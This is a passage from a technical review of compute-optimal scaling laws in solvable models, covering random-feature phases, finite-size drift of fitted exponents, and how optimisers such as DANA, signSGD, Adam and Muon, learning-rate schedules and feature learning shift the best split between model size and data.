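| Ic | b < 0.5, s > 1 | Aligned features and capacity | s/(2s+b−bs) | bs/(2s+b−bs) |

Five of the phases meet at the point b = 1, s = 1, where all the terms interact. Paquette's group leave the behaviour at this point to future work.

These exponents assume the largest stable learning rate, up to a constant factor. That is the best choice everywhere except in phases IVa and IVb, where a lower rate reduces the noise by more than it slows learning. With the best rate, the two phases merge into one with a size exponent of

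s/(1 + s + b(s − 1))

This exponent is always above 1/2, but often only slightly. With b = 0.8 and s = 1.5, it is 0.52. The square-root growth in phase IVa therefore results partly from training at too high a rate.

### Why size often grows as the square root of compute

The best model size grows as C^(1/2) in phases III, IVa and Ib, so the ratio of data to model size stays constant as compute grows. These phases together cover a large part of the range of b and s, so the constant ratio doesn't require finely adjusting either one. In the two-limit calculation, the size and data exponents could be equal only at b = 1, which made a constant ratio look like a coincidence.

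In phase III, this happens because the two terms that cross share the factor t^(−(1−1/b)). The noise term multiplies it by t^(−1) and the distorted-feature term multiplies it by N^(−1), so setting the two terms equal leaves t proportional to N, whatever the data. The conclusion of the fixed-ratio argument therefore holds in phase III even though its first two premises fail. The shrinking learning rate gives the same result in phases Ib and IVa by making the time to reach the capacity limit proportional to N.

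Paquette's group write that this "verifies theoretically the Chinchilla scaling", the equal growth of model size and data that Hoffmann's group measured and that Porian and colleagues recovered after correcting Kaplan's procedure. The theory does match the measured allocation exponent, but to explain the Chinchilla result it should also predict how fast the loss falls. Its loss exponent is above 0.5 throughout phase III and between 0.29 and 0.5 in phase IVa. Besiroglu's refit for language models gives 0.18, and of the three square-root phases, only Ib allows a value that low.

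The refit comes close to phase Ib. If its exponents for size and data, 0.348 and 0.366, correspond roughly to bs and s, then b is about 0.95 and s about 0.37. But the standard errors of 0.02 make b uncertain by about 8%, so it could also be slightly above 1. Language models would then be in phase Ia, where the size exponent is 1/(1+b), which is also close to one half when b is close to 1. The Chinchilla data therefore cannot distinguish phase Ib, where the ratio is exactly constant, from phase Ia, where it drifts slowly.

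Measurements of real features also suggest that real targets are hard. Bordelon and colleagues argue that s below 1 is more representative of real datasets, which rules out phases III and IVa. The linearised image networks they measured earlier fall in phase Ia, with b well above 1. Phase Ib requires slowly falling variances and a dataset that gains features as the model grows, which is more a mathematical device than a description of text.

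*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) states that the random-feature model "phenomenologically" captures many aspects of practical scaling experiments, and reports that transformer activations have power-law variances. This finding supports the assumption about the shape of the data, but it does not show which of the seven phases applies, because all of them have power-law variances. The square-root regime therefore matches the Chinchilla allocation but does not yet explain it. It does show that a measured exponent of one half is not evidence for equal size and data exponents, because several mechanisms produce it.

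Phases III and IV also depend on the training algorithm, because the noise term comes from SGD. A different optimiser could change the optimum, and studies such as *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) explore this for the same model. SGD also doesn't make the best possible use of the data. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) compares it with ridge regression, which solves exactly for the best weights under a penalty on large ones. If each example counts as one update, the loss along SGD's compute-optimal frontier never falls faster than the loss from ridge regression with the best penalty. This comparison ignores the compute needed to solve for the weights exactly.

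### Numerical checks and drifting exponents

Paquette's group trained students of 200 to 12,800 parameters with SGD and measured the exponents the way Hoffmann's group had for language models. The solution of the Volterra equation closely matched the simulated training curves. The results below are for the boundary between phases II and III, with b = 1.4 and s = 1.29.

| Exponent | Measured | Theory |
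|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 | 0.643 |
| Model size, from the training-curve envelope | 0.508 | 0.5 |
| Model size, from IsoFLOP parabolas | 0.525 | 0.5 |

The group repeated the measurements for 32 pairs of b and s. The loss exponents agreed well with theory and the size exponents somewhat less well, as expected near a flat minimum. With b = 1 and s = 1.4, narrowing the range of budgets from 10^6–10^8 operations to 2 × 10^6–5 × 10^7 changed the envelope's size exponent from 0.51 to 0.58, although the theoretical value is 0.5. Both fits used the same data, model and training procedure, so the whole shift came from the choice of budgets.

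Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect measurement, because the exponents in the table of phases describe very large models, and at finite sizes the true slope of the frontier keeps changing. Paquette's group solved the Volterra equation, which has no random noise, for model sizes spaced 5% apart. They measured the exponents in a narrow window of compute budgets, which they moved from 2 × 10^4 towards 2 × 10^7 operations. The loss exponent fell from 0.440 to 0.413, and the size exponent rose from 0.450 to 0.575. A single fit to the whole range gave a size exponent of 0.52, which hides the change. If compute increased another thousandfold, the best model would be 22 times larger with a size exponent of 0.450 and 53 times larger with 0.575.

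Drift of this kind can arise when a term that matters at large scale is still small in the experiment. In phase III, SGD noise becomes the main source of loss only after an initial period of training, so a small simulation may instead show the loss from aligned features crossing the loss from distorted ones. For b = 2 and s = 2, that crossing would give a size exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the correct value for large models. The points would still lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so checking the quality of the fit would not reveal the error.

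Paquette's group found that the measured exponents were still changing at the largest model sizes they could simulate in a day on one A100 GPU. Convergence is especially slow near the boundaries between phases, where two terms have nearly equal exponents and one takes a very long time to outgrow the other. In phase IVb, the measured exponents would match the theory only for models larger than any the group could simulate. However, the group suggests that about 1,000 parameters are enough in every phase if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is acceptable.

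The group see this as a possible warning about scaling laws fitted to experiments. The warning is stronger for language models, because nobody knows their correct asymptotic exponents or how many terms their loss contains. A power law that fits today's compute budgets could be approximating only part of a slowly bending curve.

### What the proofs cover

The proofs concern an approximation to SGD. The true Volterra equation depends on the student's random combinations, and Paquette's group replace the random quantities in it with a deterministic equivalent, a fixed formula from random matrix theory. They derive the exponents rigorously from this formula, but they only conjecture that its loss approaches the expected loss of SGD as N grows. Their simulations support the conjecture. The theory predicts the average loss over many runs, and when b is above 1, individual runs vary around that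 average however large the model is.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*. They account for a finite dataset, a finite model and SGD noise at once, and recover the earlier results of both Bordelon's and Paquette's groups. This agreement makes an error in either calculation less likely. But they also start from a simplified version of the SGD equations, and they cite earlier work to support the simplification's accuracy instead of proving it in full.

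The main theorem requires b above 0.5. Below that value, the sum of k^(−2b) that produced the noise term no longer converges, and the noise stops following a power law. The results for phase Ic and for the part of Ib with b below 0.5 are therefore conjectures, based on the expectation that noise does not matter there. The theorem also excludes extremely easy targets, with s above 3 + 1/b, and the boundaries between phases, where logarithmic factors can appear.

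The model has no power law when bs is negative (α + β < 1/2 in the notation of Paquette's group). The features far down the list then together outweigh the leading ones. Because the data always have more features than the student has parameters, a student of any size misses a substantial part of the target. Its lowest possible loss therefore does not approach zero as N grows, and a larger computing budget cannot remove the remainder. The group note that this result depends on their assumption about the number of features and could change in more realistic models that relax it.

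## How the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule move the optimum

The fourth premise of the argument for a fixed ratio is that developers use the same training procedure at every model size and tune it well. The solvable models in the last two sections use plain SGD, mostly at a constant learning rate, but developers usually train language models with other optimisers, such as Adam, and change the learning rate during the run. Whether these differences move the optimum depends on what they improve.

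### Constant factors and exponents

Suppose a model learns as much from one example with a new optimiser as it did from g examples with the old one. Then gD replaces D in the additive law, and the lowest loss at a compute budget C equals the old optimiser's lowest loss at gC. The developer saves the same share of compute at every budget, and neither the loss exponent nor the allocation exponent changes.

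The best ratio of data to parameters does change. If the size and data exponents are equal, the best ratio of gD to N equals the old best ratio of D to N, so the best D/N is divided by g. An optimiser that made each token as useful as two (g = 2) would lower a best ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to 10. The ratio would still be constant, but its value would depend on the optimiser.

A change in the loss exponent matters more as compute budgets grow. Suppose two optimisers start at the same excess loss, with loss exponents of 0.18 and 0.20. To match what the first achieves with 1,000 times more compute, the second needs only 501 times more, about half as much. When the first uses a million times more, the second needs about a quarter as much. The allocation exponent may change too. If it does, developers who keep the old rule will train models of the wrong size, and the error will grow with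 the budget.

### Momentum that depends on model size

Momentum adds a running total of earlier gradients to each update, so updates grow larger in directions where the gradients consistently agree. Ordinary momentum shrinks this total by a constant factor at each step. A common setting keeps 90% of it, so each gradient's influence fades over about ten updates.

*Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary momentum leaves SGD's exponents unchanged in the random-feature model. Over thousands of updates, momentum with a ten-step memory acts like a higher learning rate, equal to the rate on the current gradient plus the ratio of the momentum rate to the forgetting rate. Stability limits this combined rate as it does plain SGD's learning rate, so momentum can improve the loss only by a constant factor.

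An alternative, dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration (DANA), decays past gradients more slowly as training goes on, so its memory always covers a fixed share of the run so far. A long memory also accumulates SGD noise, and training diverges unless the momentum rate is small. The simpler version, DANA-constant, sets this rate proportional to 1/N. After t updates, it has made about as much progress as SGD makes in t²/N updates, so it is faster than SGD only once t exceeds N.

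DANA-decaying removes this delay. After t updates, only about t^(1/b) features have had time to matter, so early in training the momentum rate can be much higher than 1/N. The algorithm sets it proportional to t^(−1/b), and t updates then do the work of about

t^(2−1/b)

With b = 2, a million momentum updates match a billion SGD updates, up to a constant factor. The equivalent number of SGD updates grows as a power of the number of momentum updates, with an exponent above 1 only when b is above 1. Ferbach's group leave open whether any momentum method can improve on SGD's exponents when b is below 1.

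To find the new optimum, substitute this expression for t in SGD's four loss terms. For a hard target (s below 1), the best strategy is still to train each model to its capacity limit, which SGD reaches after about N^b updates. DANA-decaying reaches it when t^(2−1/b) = N^b, or

t = N^(b²/(2b−1))

With b = 2, the number of updates needed grows as N^(4/3) instead of N². Compute then grows as N^(7/3), so the best model size grows as C^(3/7). The table shows the results for b = 2 and s = 0.75.

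| Algorithm | Size exponent | Steps exponent | Loss exponent | Fall in loss for 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without ordinary momentum | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 32 times |
| DANA-constant | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 63 times |
| DANA-decaying | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 85 times |

DANA-decaying is faster than SGD and needs fewer steps per parameter, so more of any added compute should go into model size. When b is close to 1, the best number of steps per parameter barely grows with compute under DANA-decaying. For b = 1.25, a thousand times more compute raises that number by a factor of 2.2 with SGD but only 1.15 with DANA-decaying.

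For easy targets, the optimiser can also change the optimal stopping point. SGD runs should stop once distorted features become the main source of loss, but DANA-decaying runs with b above about 2.6 should continue to the capacity limit, because DANA-decaying gets through the distorted-feature stage much faster. Ferbach and colleagues note that with b above 1, DANA-decaying has no phase in which the best model size grows as C^(1/2). The square-root growth seen with SGD for very easy targets therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

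These results apply to a fixed batch size and a simplified version of the loss equations. In simulations, the measured loss exponents were within 0.09 of the predicted values, and the size exponents were within 0.13.

Ferbach's group also tested DANA on language models, training two-layer LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on web text from the C4 dataset. Nobody knows the right value of b for such a network, so they made the momentum rate decay as t^(−κ) and tried several values of κ. Training diverged when κ was below 0.6. From 0.6 to 0.9 the loss exponent was better than SGD's, and was best at 0.7. From 1.0 upwards it was the same as SGD's. Ordinary momentum again did not improve the exponent.

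The random-feature model predicts the same three ranges, which supports the mechanism better than a single improved run would. If κ = 1/b holds for LSTMs, the best κ corresponds to b of about 1.4, but the researchers caution that it is unclear what this exponent means outside the random-feature model. The LSTM experiment compared DANA with SGD, not Adam, so it does not show that DANA would improve on current practice.

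### Updates that use only the sign of the slope

Adam divides each parameter's slope by a running estimate of its typical size, so parameters with small slopes still move at a useful speed. Theorists often study a simpler algorithm, signSGD, which uses only the sign of each slope:

new value = old value − learning rate × sign of slope

Adam reduces to signSGD when its running averages have no memory. In *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, Kim, Song and Yun solve the random-feature model for signSGD without label noise. The loss has the same four sources as under SGD but differs in two properties.

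First, SGD's steps shrink with the gradient as the loss falls, while signSGD's steps stay the same size, so signSGD learns faster late in the run. If an aligned or distorted term falls as t^(−x) under SGD, it falls as t^(−2x/(2−x)) under signSGD at a fixed learning rate and model size.

Second, the noise from signSGD does not fade during training. With learning rate η and b above 1, it adds about η²N to the loss, so the learning rate has to fall as models grow. Kim's group find that the compute-optimal loss exponent is zero at the largest stable learning rate. The premise that developers use the same procedure at every size must therefore mean that they use the same rule for choosing the settings, because using the same settings would spoil the scaling law.

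For a hard target, the two effects cancel. Keeping the noise as low as the capacity limit, N^(−bs), requires a learning rate of N^(−(1+bs)/2). At that rate, reaching the limit takes N^b updates, the same as with SGD. The table gives the optimum for all combinations of b and s, using the formulas of Kim's group rewritten in terms of these exponents.

| Range | Best learning rate | Size exponent | Loss exponent |
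|---|---|---|---|
| b > 1, s < 1 | N^(−(1+bs)/2) | 1/(1+b) | bs/(1+b) |
| b < 1, s < 1 | N^(−(2+bs−b)/2) | 1/2 | bs/2 |
| b < 1, 1 < s < 2 | N^(−1) | s/(2s+b−bs) | bs/(2s+b−bs) |
| b < 1, s > 2 | N^(−1) | 2/(4−b) | 2b/(4−b) |
| b > 1, 1 < s < 2 | N^(−(1+2bs−b)/(2(1+bs−b))) | (1+bs−b)/(1+bs) | bs/(1+bs) |
| b > 1, s > 2 | N^(−(3b+1)/(2b+2)) | (1+b)/(1+2b) | 2b/(1+2b) |

SignSGD improves on SGD mainly in phases III and IV, where SGD noise limits the loss. A smaller learning rate reduces signSGD's noise to the level of the loss from unlearned features. Under SGD with b above 1, a smaller rate increases the noise term at the end of training because it also slows the removal of earlier noise. SignSGD's improvement extends across both phases, except for very easy targets with b between one half and two thirds.

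With b = 2, the three algorithms have the following exponents.

| Target | SGD: size, loss | SignSGD: size, loss | DANA-decaying: size, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.75 | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.43, 0.64 |
| s = 1.25 | 0.43, 0.71 | 0.43, 0.71 | 0.53, 0.88 |
| s = 2 | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.90 |

A learning-rate schedule can improve signSGD further. The warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the rate at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Progress on the target depends on the sum of the learning rates over the whole run, but later updates remove most of the earlier noise, so the remaining noise depends mostly on the rates near the end. Lowering the rate late therefore reduces noise without slowing progress much. Kim's group prove that this schedule raises the loss exponent when b is above 1 and s is below 2(b−1)/(2b−1). With b = 2 and s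 = 0.25, the exponent rises from 0.167 to at least 0.194. SGD gets no such benefit for targets this hard unless the labels are noisy.

They conjecture that Adam follows the same law as signSGD when it averages its estimate of gradient size over many steps. The argument is heuristic, but the exponents they measured for Adam in the random-feature model agreed well with those in the table. Ferbach's group found that Adam with a decaying learning rate appeared to scale like SGD in their example. The two findings are compatible if that example lay outside the phases where SGD noise is the bottleneck.

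### The best schedule when labels are noisy

With noisy labels, the schedule matters for SGD too. At a constant learning rate η, label noise adds an error proportional to η that does not shrink during training. Longer runs therefore need a lower rate, which slows learning. In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori use optimal control theory to find the schedule with the lowest final loss for a run of T updates. Their student model receives the N features with the largest variance instead of random combinations of features.

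The best schedule depends on whether s is above or below 1 − 1/b, the same boundary that appeared in the theorem of Lin's group. Above it, in what they call the easy phase, the best learning rate is

T^(−(1−b/a)) × (1 − t/T)^(2b−1), where a = 1 + bs

Longer runs start at a lower learning rate, and the rate falls throughout training. In the hard phase, where s is below the boundary, unlearned features cause more of the loss than noise does. The best schedule in this phase stays at the highest stable rate for most of the run and decays only near the end. The share of the run spent decaying shrinks as T^(−(b−a)/(2b−1)).

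For a constant learning rate, the best excess loss falls as T^(−s/(1+s)). The optimal schedule improves this to T^(−bs/(1+bs)) in the easy phase and T^(−s) in the hard phase. At a fixed batch size, T is proportional to the number of examples, D. Balancing each of these rates against the size term, N^(−bs), gives the best allocation, which for the optimal schedule is the one that Lin's group found:

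| Procedure | Size exponent | Data exponent | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, either phase | 1/(1+b+bs) | (b+bs)/(1+b+bs) | bs/(1+b+bs) |
| Optimal schedule, easy phase | 1/(2+bs) | (1+bs)/(2+bs) | bs/(2+bs) |
| Optimal schedule, hard phase | 1/(1+b) | b/(1+b) | bs/(1+b) |

With b = 2 and s = 1, the optimal schedule raises the size exponent from 0.20 to 0.25 and the loss exponent from 0.40 to 0.50. A decaying learning rate can therefore change both exponents, not just lower the loss by a constant factor.

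This seems to conflict with experiments by Porian's group, in which decay lowered the loss but barely changed which model size was best. But the formulas for a constant rate and for the easy phase become identical as b approaches 1. With b = 1.1 and s = 0.35, the size exponents are 0.40 and 0.42, a difference that would be hard to measure near a flat minimum. The experiments are therefore compatible with the theory if language data have slowly falling variances.

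The exact shape of the decay affects only the constant factor, provided the rate approaches zero quickly enough at the end. But the schedule has to depend on the planned length of the run. Bordelon and Mori show that schedules in which the rate falls as a power of the number of updates so far do no better than a well-chosen constant rate. This supports giving each run in a scaling experiment its own schedule.

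Their experiments suggest that real tasks can belong to either phase. For image networks trained with SGD and a decaying learning rate on CIFAR-5M, the best initial rate stayed about the same as runs grew longer, as in the hard phase. For transformers with 125 million non-embedding parameters, trained with Adam on web text, the best initial rate fell as runs grew longer, as in the easy phase. The transformer result is indirect evidence, because the theory describes SGD on fixed features.

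Bordelon and Mori also optimised momentum and the learning rate together. This improved the exponent in the hard phase but not in the easy phase, where SGD with a good learning-rate schedule already reaches the minimax rate. The minimax rate is the fastest rate that any method can guarantee over all problems of a given difficulty, using a given number of noisy examples.

### Why results for sign methods differ

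Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, find that signSGD uses noisy data more efficiently on hard targets. With the best schedule, its excess loss falls as D to the power

−min(2s, bs/(1+bs))

compared with −min(s, bs/(1+bs)) for SGD. With b = 2 and s = 0.25, the loss falls as D^(−0.33) instead of D^(−0.25). On targets with s above 1 − 1/b, both methods reach the minimax rate, so neither makes better use of the data. But for s up to 3/2 − 1/b, signSGD keeps this efficiency at larger batch sizes than SGD does, so it needs fewer updates for the same number of examples.

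The improvement comes from the noise in the gradient. If a slope is small compared with its noise, the sign of a noisy measurement is right only slightly more often than wrong, and its average is proportional to the slope divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Wang's group assume that the noise variance along each feature is proportional to the feature's own variance, k^(−b). Dividing by the standard deviation then changes the learning speed from k^(−b) to k^(−b/2), which narrows the gap between fast and slow features. In suitable units of time, signSGD learns about t^(2/b) features instead of t^(1/b), but it also takes longer to remove noise.

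Their student has unlimited size, so there is no trade-off between model size and training steps. If a size term of N^(−bs) were added, as in Bordelon and Mori's model, the best size for b = 2 and s = 0.25 would grow as C^0.40 with signSGD and as C^0.33 with SGD.

Kim's group found no such improvement on hard targets at a constant learning rate, mainly because of the choice of coordinates. SignSGD treats each parameter separately, and in the model of Wang's group each parameter corresponds to one feature, so signSGD rescales each feature separately. In the random-feature model, each parameter multiplies a random mixture of features, and all the mixtures have similar variances, so signSGD can't speed up the slow features relative to the fast ones. SignSGD's advantage shrank when Wang and colleagues rotated the features so that they no longer lined up with the parameters, and also when they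 gave the noise the same variance in every direction.

In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) also found no improvement from sign-based updates. They trained random-feature students of up to 5,000 parameters with five optimisers and measured how loss fell with model size. For b = 2, the exponents and 95% confidence intervals were as follows:

| Method | Exponent of loss against model size |
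|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.118 ± 0.066 |
| Sign of each slope | 0.079 ± 0.192 |
| Slopes rescaled separately, as in Adam | 0.163 ± 0.069 |
| Rescaling of the whole gradient, as in Muon | 0.308 ± 0.026 |
| Exact solution for the best weights | 0.314 ± 0.023 |

The interval for the sign method is too wide to rule out an improvement. The method's learning rate was also chosen from only three values, although the best rate depends strongly on model size. The gradients came from the full training set, so there was no minibatch noise to cause the rescaling that Wang's group describes.

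None of these exponents is compute-optimal. Every model except those solved exactly trained for 2,000 steps, regardless of its size. The exponent for gradient descent is therefore low partly because large models stopped training too early. The comparison also ignores the extra computation needed to rescale the gradient or solve for the weights. The experiment shows that the optimiser can change the scaling exponent measured at a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't show how to divide a compute budget between model size and training steps.

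### Muon

The parameters of a network layer form a matrix, and so do the slopes of the loss with respect to those parameters. Muon averages the slopes over recent batches, splits the resulting matrix into independent directions and gives every direction the same strength. Unlike signSGD, it doesn't need the important directions to line up with individual parameters.

In *Phases of Muon*, Paquette, Marshall and colleagues (2026) analyse Muon for a linear model whose parameters form a matrix. With large batches, Muon learns feature k at a speed proportional to k^(−b/2) instead of k^(−b), however the features are oriented. SignSGD does the same if the features line up with the parameters, but gets none of this benefit if their orientation is random. This agrees with the explanation for the different signSGD results.

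For random orientations, a hard target and noiseless labels, the number of updates needed to reach a loss ε grows as ε^(−1/(2s)) for Muon and ε^(−1/s) for signSGD. With s = 0.5, reaching a loss ten times lower takes ten times as many updates with Muon and a hundred times as many with signSGD.

When b is below 2, Muon also has a disadvantage that grows with the size of the matrix, because equalising the directions directs part of each update to many low-variance features that contribute little to the loss. If b is between 1 and 2 and the target is not too easy, signSGD reaches moderate losses faster, while Muon reaches low losses faster. If b is below 1, Muon can at best match signSGD's speed. With small batches, Muon can speed up learning of only the leading features, because the batch contains too little information about the rest. When all features have the same variance, the two algorithms'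 speeds differ by at most a factor of about two.

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that stores query-answer pairs, some much more common than others. When labels are noisy and the frequencies follow a power law, the paper derives a better scaling law for Muon than for gradient descent. Its version of a sign method could match Muon only if it were given the hidden structure of the tasks in advance.

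None of this yet gives a compute-optimal allocation for large models trained with Muon, which Paquette's group leave to future work. The transformer experiments that Ramani and Jain review differ on whether the gain is a constant factor. In one, Muon matched AdamW, a common version of Adam, with 52% of the compute. In another, carefully tuned methods of this kind reduced compute by a factor of about 1.4 at sizes from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A third found that the advantage shrank from 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

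If the 52% figure held at every scale and Muon worked by making better use of data, the best number of tokens per parameter would fall by nearly half while the allocation exponent stayed the same. If Muon's advantage shrank with scale, its frontier would instead be slightly flatter than AdamW's over that range. Neither case matches the steeper frontier that the theory suggests for data with quickly falling variances.

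### A frontier for each class of algorithms

The training procedure can change both exponents, so a definition of compute-optimal training has to specify which procedures are allowed. For a class of algorithms, the frontier is the lowest loss that any algorithm in the class can reach with any model size at a given compute budget. The class has to include the rules for setting the learning rate, momentum and batch size. Adding an algorithm to the class can lower the frontier but never raise it. DANA, for example, includes plain SGD as the case with no momentum.

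The optimal model size also depends on the class of algorithms. In the example with b = 2 and s = 0.75, when compute increases a millionfold, the optimal model becomes 100 times larger under SGD and about 370 times larger under DANA-decaying. Even if the two rules agreed before the increase, following the SGD rule while training with DANA-decaying would then give a model less than a third of the optimal size. "Compute-optimal" is therefore defined only for a given class of algorithms and a given dataset.

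A frontier for all possible algorithms would avoid this dependence, but it would require a lower bound on the loss that no algorithm could beat at a given compute budget. No such bound appears to be known for the random-feature model or for language models. Existing lower bounds cover less:

- **Limited data.** The minimax rate D^(−bs/(1+bs)) applies to every method that learns from D noisy examples, but it limits data rather than compute. It also describes the worst problem in a class. Ferbach and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to their noiseless model with a fixed target, where SGD and DANA learn faster than the minimax rate.
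- **Methods that use only gradients.** *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives a compute bound for transformers whose parameters stay close to their starting values. For any method that relies only on gradients, some dataset and starting point make learning at least this slow. The bound does not cover methods that use other information, and a gap remains between its exponent and the one that the paper proves achievable.
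- **A single algorithm.** *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves what it describes as the first lower bound for Muon. It shows that the paper's own guarantee for Muon cannot be improved in the worst case, which leaves open whether a different algorithm could do better.

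## Models that learn features or separate skills

The random-feature models of the last three sections train only the weights on a fixed set of features. Real networks also change the features, and Bordelon's group found that ordinary image networks improve much faster with compute than versions with frozen features. Whether feature learning also changes the best trade-off between model size and training steps depends on which part of the loss it reduces faster.

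### Features that change during training

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and colleagues train both layers of a linear student. The first layer forms N features, and the second combines them. A constant γ sets how fast the features change, and setting γ = 0 reduces the model to the random-feature model.

Training strengthens some combinations of the N initial features and weakens others, but it cannot create a feature outside the space they span. Without this restriction, a student with a single feature could turn that feature into the target, and model size would not matter.

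Training both layers speeds up learning because each layer's gradient is proportional to the weights in the other, so larger weights produce larger updates. If the target is easy (source exponent s above 1), the squares of the weights needed to fit it have a finite sum, so the weights stop growing and feature learning improves the loss by at most a constant factor. If the target is hard (s below 1), the sum is infinite, and the weights grow for as long as the student keeps learning new features.

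The new exponent follows from a consistency condition. Suppose that the loss of an unlimited student falls as t^(−r), with r below 1. Bordelon's group show that the speed of learning then grows as t^(1−r), so t updates do the work of about t^(2−r) updates on fixed features. On fixed features the loss would fall as t^(−s), so it now falls as t^(−s(2−r)). The two expressions for the loss agree only if r = s(2 − r), which gives

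excess loss ∝ t^(−2s/(1+s))

For very hard targets, with s near 0, the exponent almost doubles. At s = 1, the formula gives the old exponent, and for s > 1, the speed of learning stops growing.

The value of γ does not affect the exponent, but it determines when the faster decline begins. With s = 0.5, if the features change a tenth as fast, that decline takes 1,000 times as long to begin.

Model size limits the student as before, because the initial features still restrict what it can represent. The excess loss for a hard target is therefore

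N^(−bs) + t^(−2s/(1+s))

With C = Nt, the general solution for the additive law gives

N* ∝ C^(2/(2+b(1+s)))

excess loss ∝ C^(−2bs/(2+b(1+s)))

For b = 2 and s = 0.5, the size term is 1/N and the time term improves from t^(−1/2) to t^(−2/3). The allocation exponent and the loss exponent both rise from 1/3 to 0.4. With a thousand times more compute, the best model is 16 times larger instead of 10 times, and its excess loss falls by a factor of 16 instead of 10. Because training takes fewer steps to reach a given loss, more of the added compute should go into model size.

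The table shows how the change depends on the target when b = 2.

| s | Size exponent, fixed features | Size exponent, learned features | Loss exponent, fixed features | Loss exponent, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Feature learning also makes it easier to reconcile the theory with language models. With fixed features, equal exponents for model size and data would require b = 1, which the model excludes. With feature learning, they require b(1 + s) = 2, which many hard targets can satisfy with b between 1 and 2. Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla data, with exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, would correspond to b of about 1.6 and s of about 0.22. Nobody has measured b and s for these language models, so this shows only that the theory can fit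 the data.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

Bordelon's group first trained networks to fit functions on a circle. Each target was a sum of waves whose amplitudes fell as a power of their frequency, and the network's activation function determined b, so the group could set b and s in advance. In four-layer networks of width 512, the loss fell with training time at very close to the predicted rate, for targets with s above and below 1.

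The prediction also held for MNIST-1M, a large set of handwritten digits generated by a diffusion model. On CIFAR-5M, the small-image dataset from the earlier experiments, image networks followed the predicted exponent at first and then improved faster than predicted, especially when their features changed quickly. This is probably because a deep nonlinear network can build features that are not combinations of its initial ones.

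In these experiments the group measured the time exponent, but it checked the compute-optimal frontier only in simulations of the solvable model. The implied change in allocation for real networks could be large. With b = 2.0 and s = 0.075, the values measured earlier for image networks, the size exponent rises from 0.33 to 0.48. The loss exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.07, so halving the excess loss would take about 15,000 times as much compute instead of about a million. Since the networks on CIFAR-5M eventually improved faster than the theory predicted, even the revised exponents may be too low.

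### Skills of different frequency

Another group of models divides knowledge into separate skills, some needed much more often than others. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, study the multitask sparse parity problem. Each input is a string of bits. Some of the bits say which task to perform, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among three particular other bits is odd or even. Each task uses its own three bits, so learning one does not help with another. The k-th most common task appears with a frequency proportional to

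k^(−(1+a)), with a above 0

Their solvable student model can represent the N most common skills, with the strength of each given by the product of two trainable numbers. Growth in one number speeds up growth in the other, so a skill's strength stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly. This delay is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, so the k-th most common skill takes about k^(1+a) updates to learn.

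After t updates, the student has learned roughly t^(1/(1+a)) skills. The excess loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it still lacks, which is about K^(−a) once it has learned K skills. The excess loss therefore falls as t^(−a/(1+a)) when training time is the only limit and as N^(−a) when size N is.

For the same reason as in the random-feature model, the optimum is to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill that the model has room for. The N-th skill takes about N^(1+a) updates, so compute is proportional to N^(2+a), and

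N* ∝ C^(1/(2+a))

t* ∝ C^((1+a)/(2+a))

excess loss ∝ C^(−a/(2+a))

With a = 0.6, the best model size grows as C^0.38 and the number of updates as C^0.62, the same as the random-feature result for hard targets with b = 1 + a. Learning each skill abruptly therefore does not by itself change the allocation, because adding up many skills with different waiting times gives a smooth power law.

The student has the correct function for each skill built in, whereas a real network must discover it. Nam and colleagues accounted for this with one constant, fitted to a two-layer network learning a single skill. With that constant fixed, the model predicted when the network would learn each of five skills as training time increased. This is good evidence for the model's account of the order and timing of learning. But they tested the compute-optimal law only in simulations of the solvable model, and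 for a = 0.3 the simulated frontier fell faster than the predicted power law.

Rare features can produce the same allocation even without a limit on training time. In the model from *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, even a student trained to completion cannot learn a feature that never appeared in its data. If feature k appears in a fraction k^(−(1+a)) of the examples, D examples contain only about D^(1/(1+a)) features. Matching that number to N gives D ∝ N^(1+a), so most of any added compute should go into data.

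### Networks that discover their own directions

In the parity model, the skills cannot interfere with one another. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove a similar law without this assumption in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their teacher is a two-layer network whose neurons each respond to a different direction in the input. The k-th neuron has output weight k^(−q), where q > 1/2. The student is also a two-layer network, and SGD trains both of its layers together.

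The student's neurons start almost unaligned with the teacher's, and each stays that way for a long time before it aligns with one direction. That direction then no longer contributes to the error, so the remaining neurons can align with others. A student needs only slightly more neurons than directions to learn.

At a fixed learning rate, the search for direction k takes a time proportional to k^q, because stronger directions produce larger gradients. A student with N neurons should therefore train for about N^q updates. If compute is the number of neurons times the number of updates,

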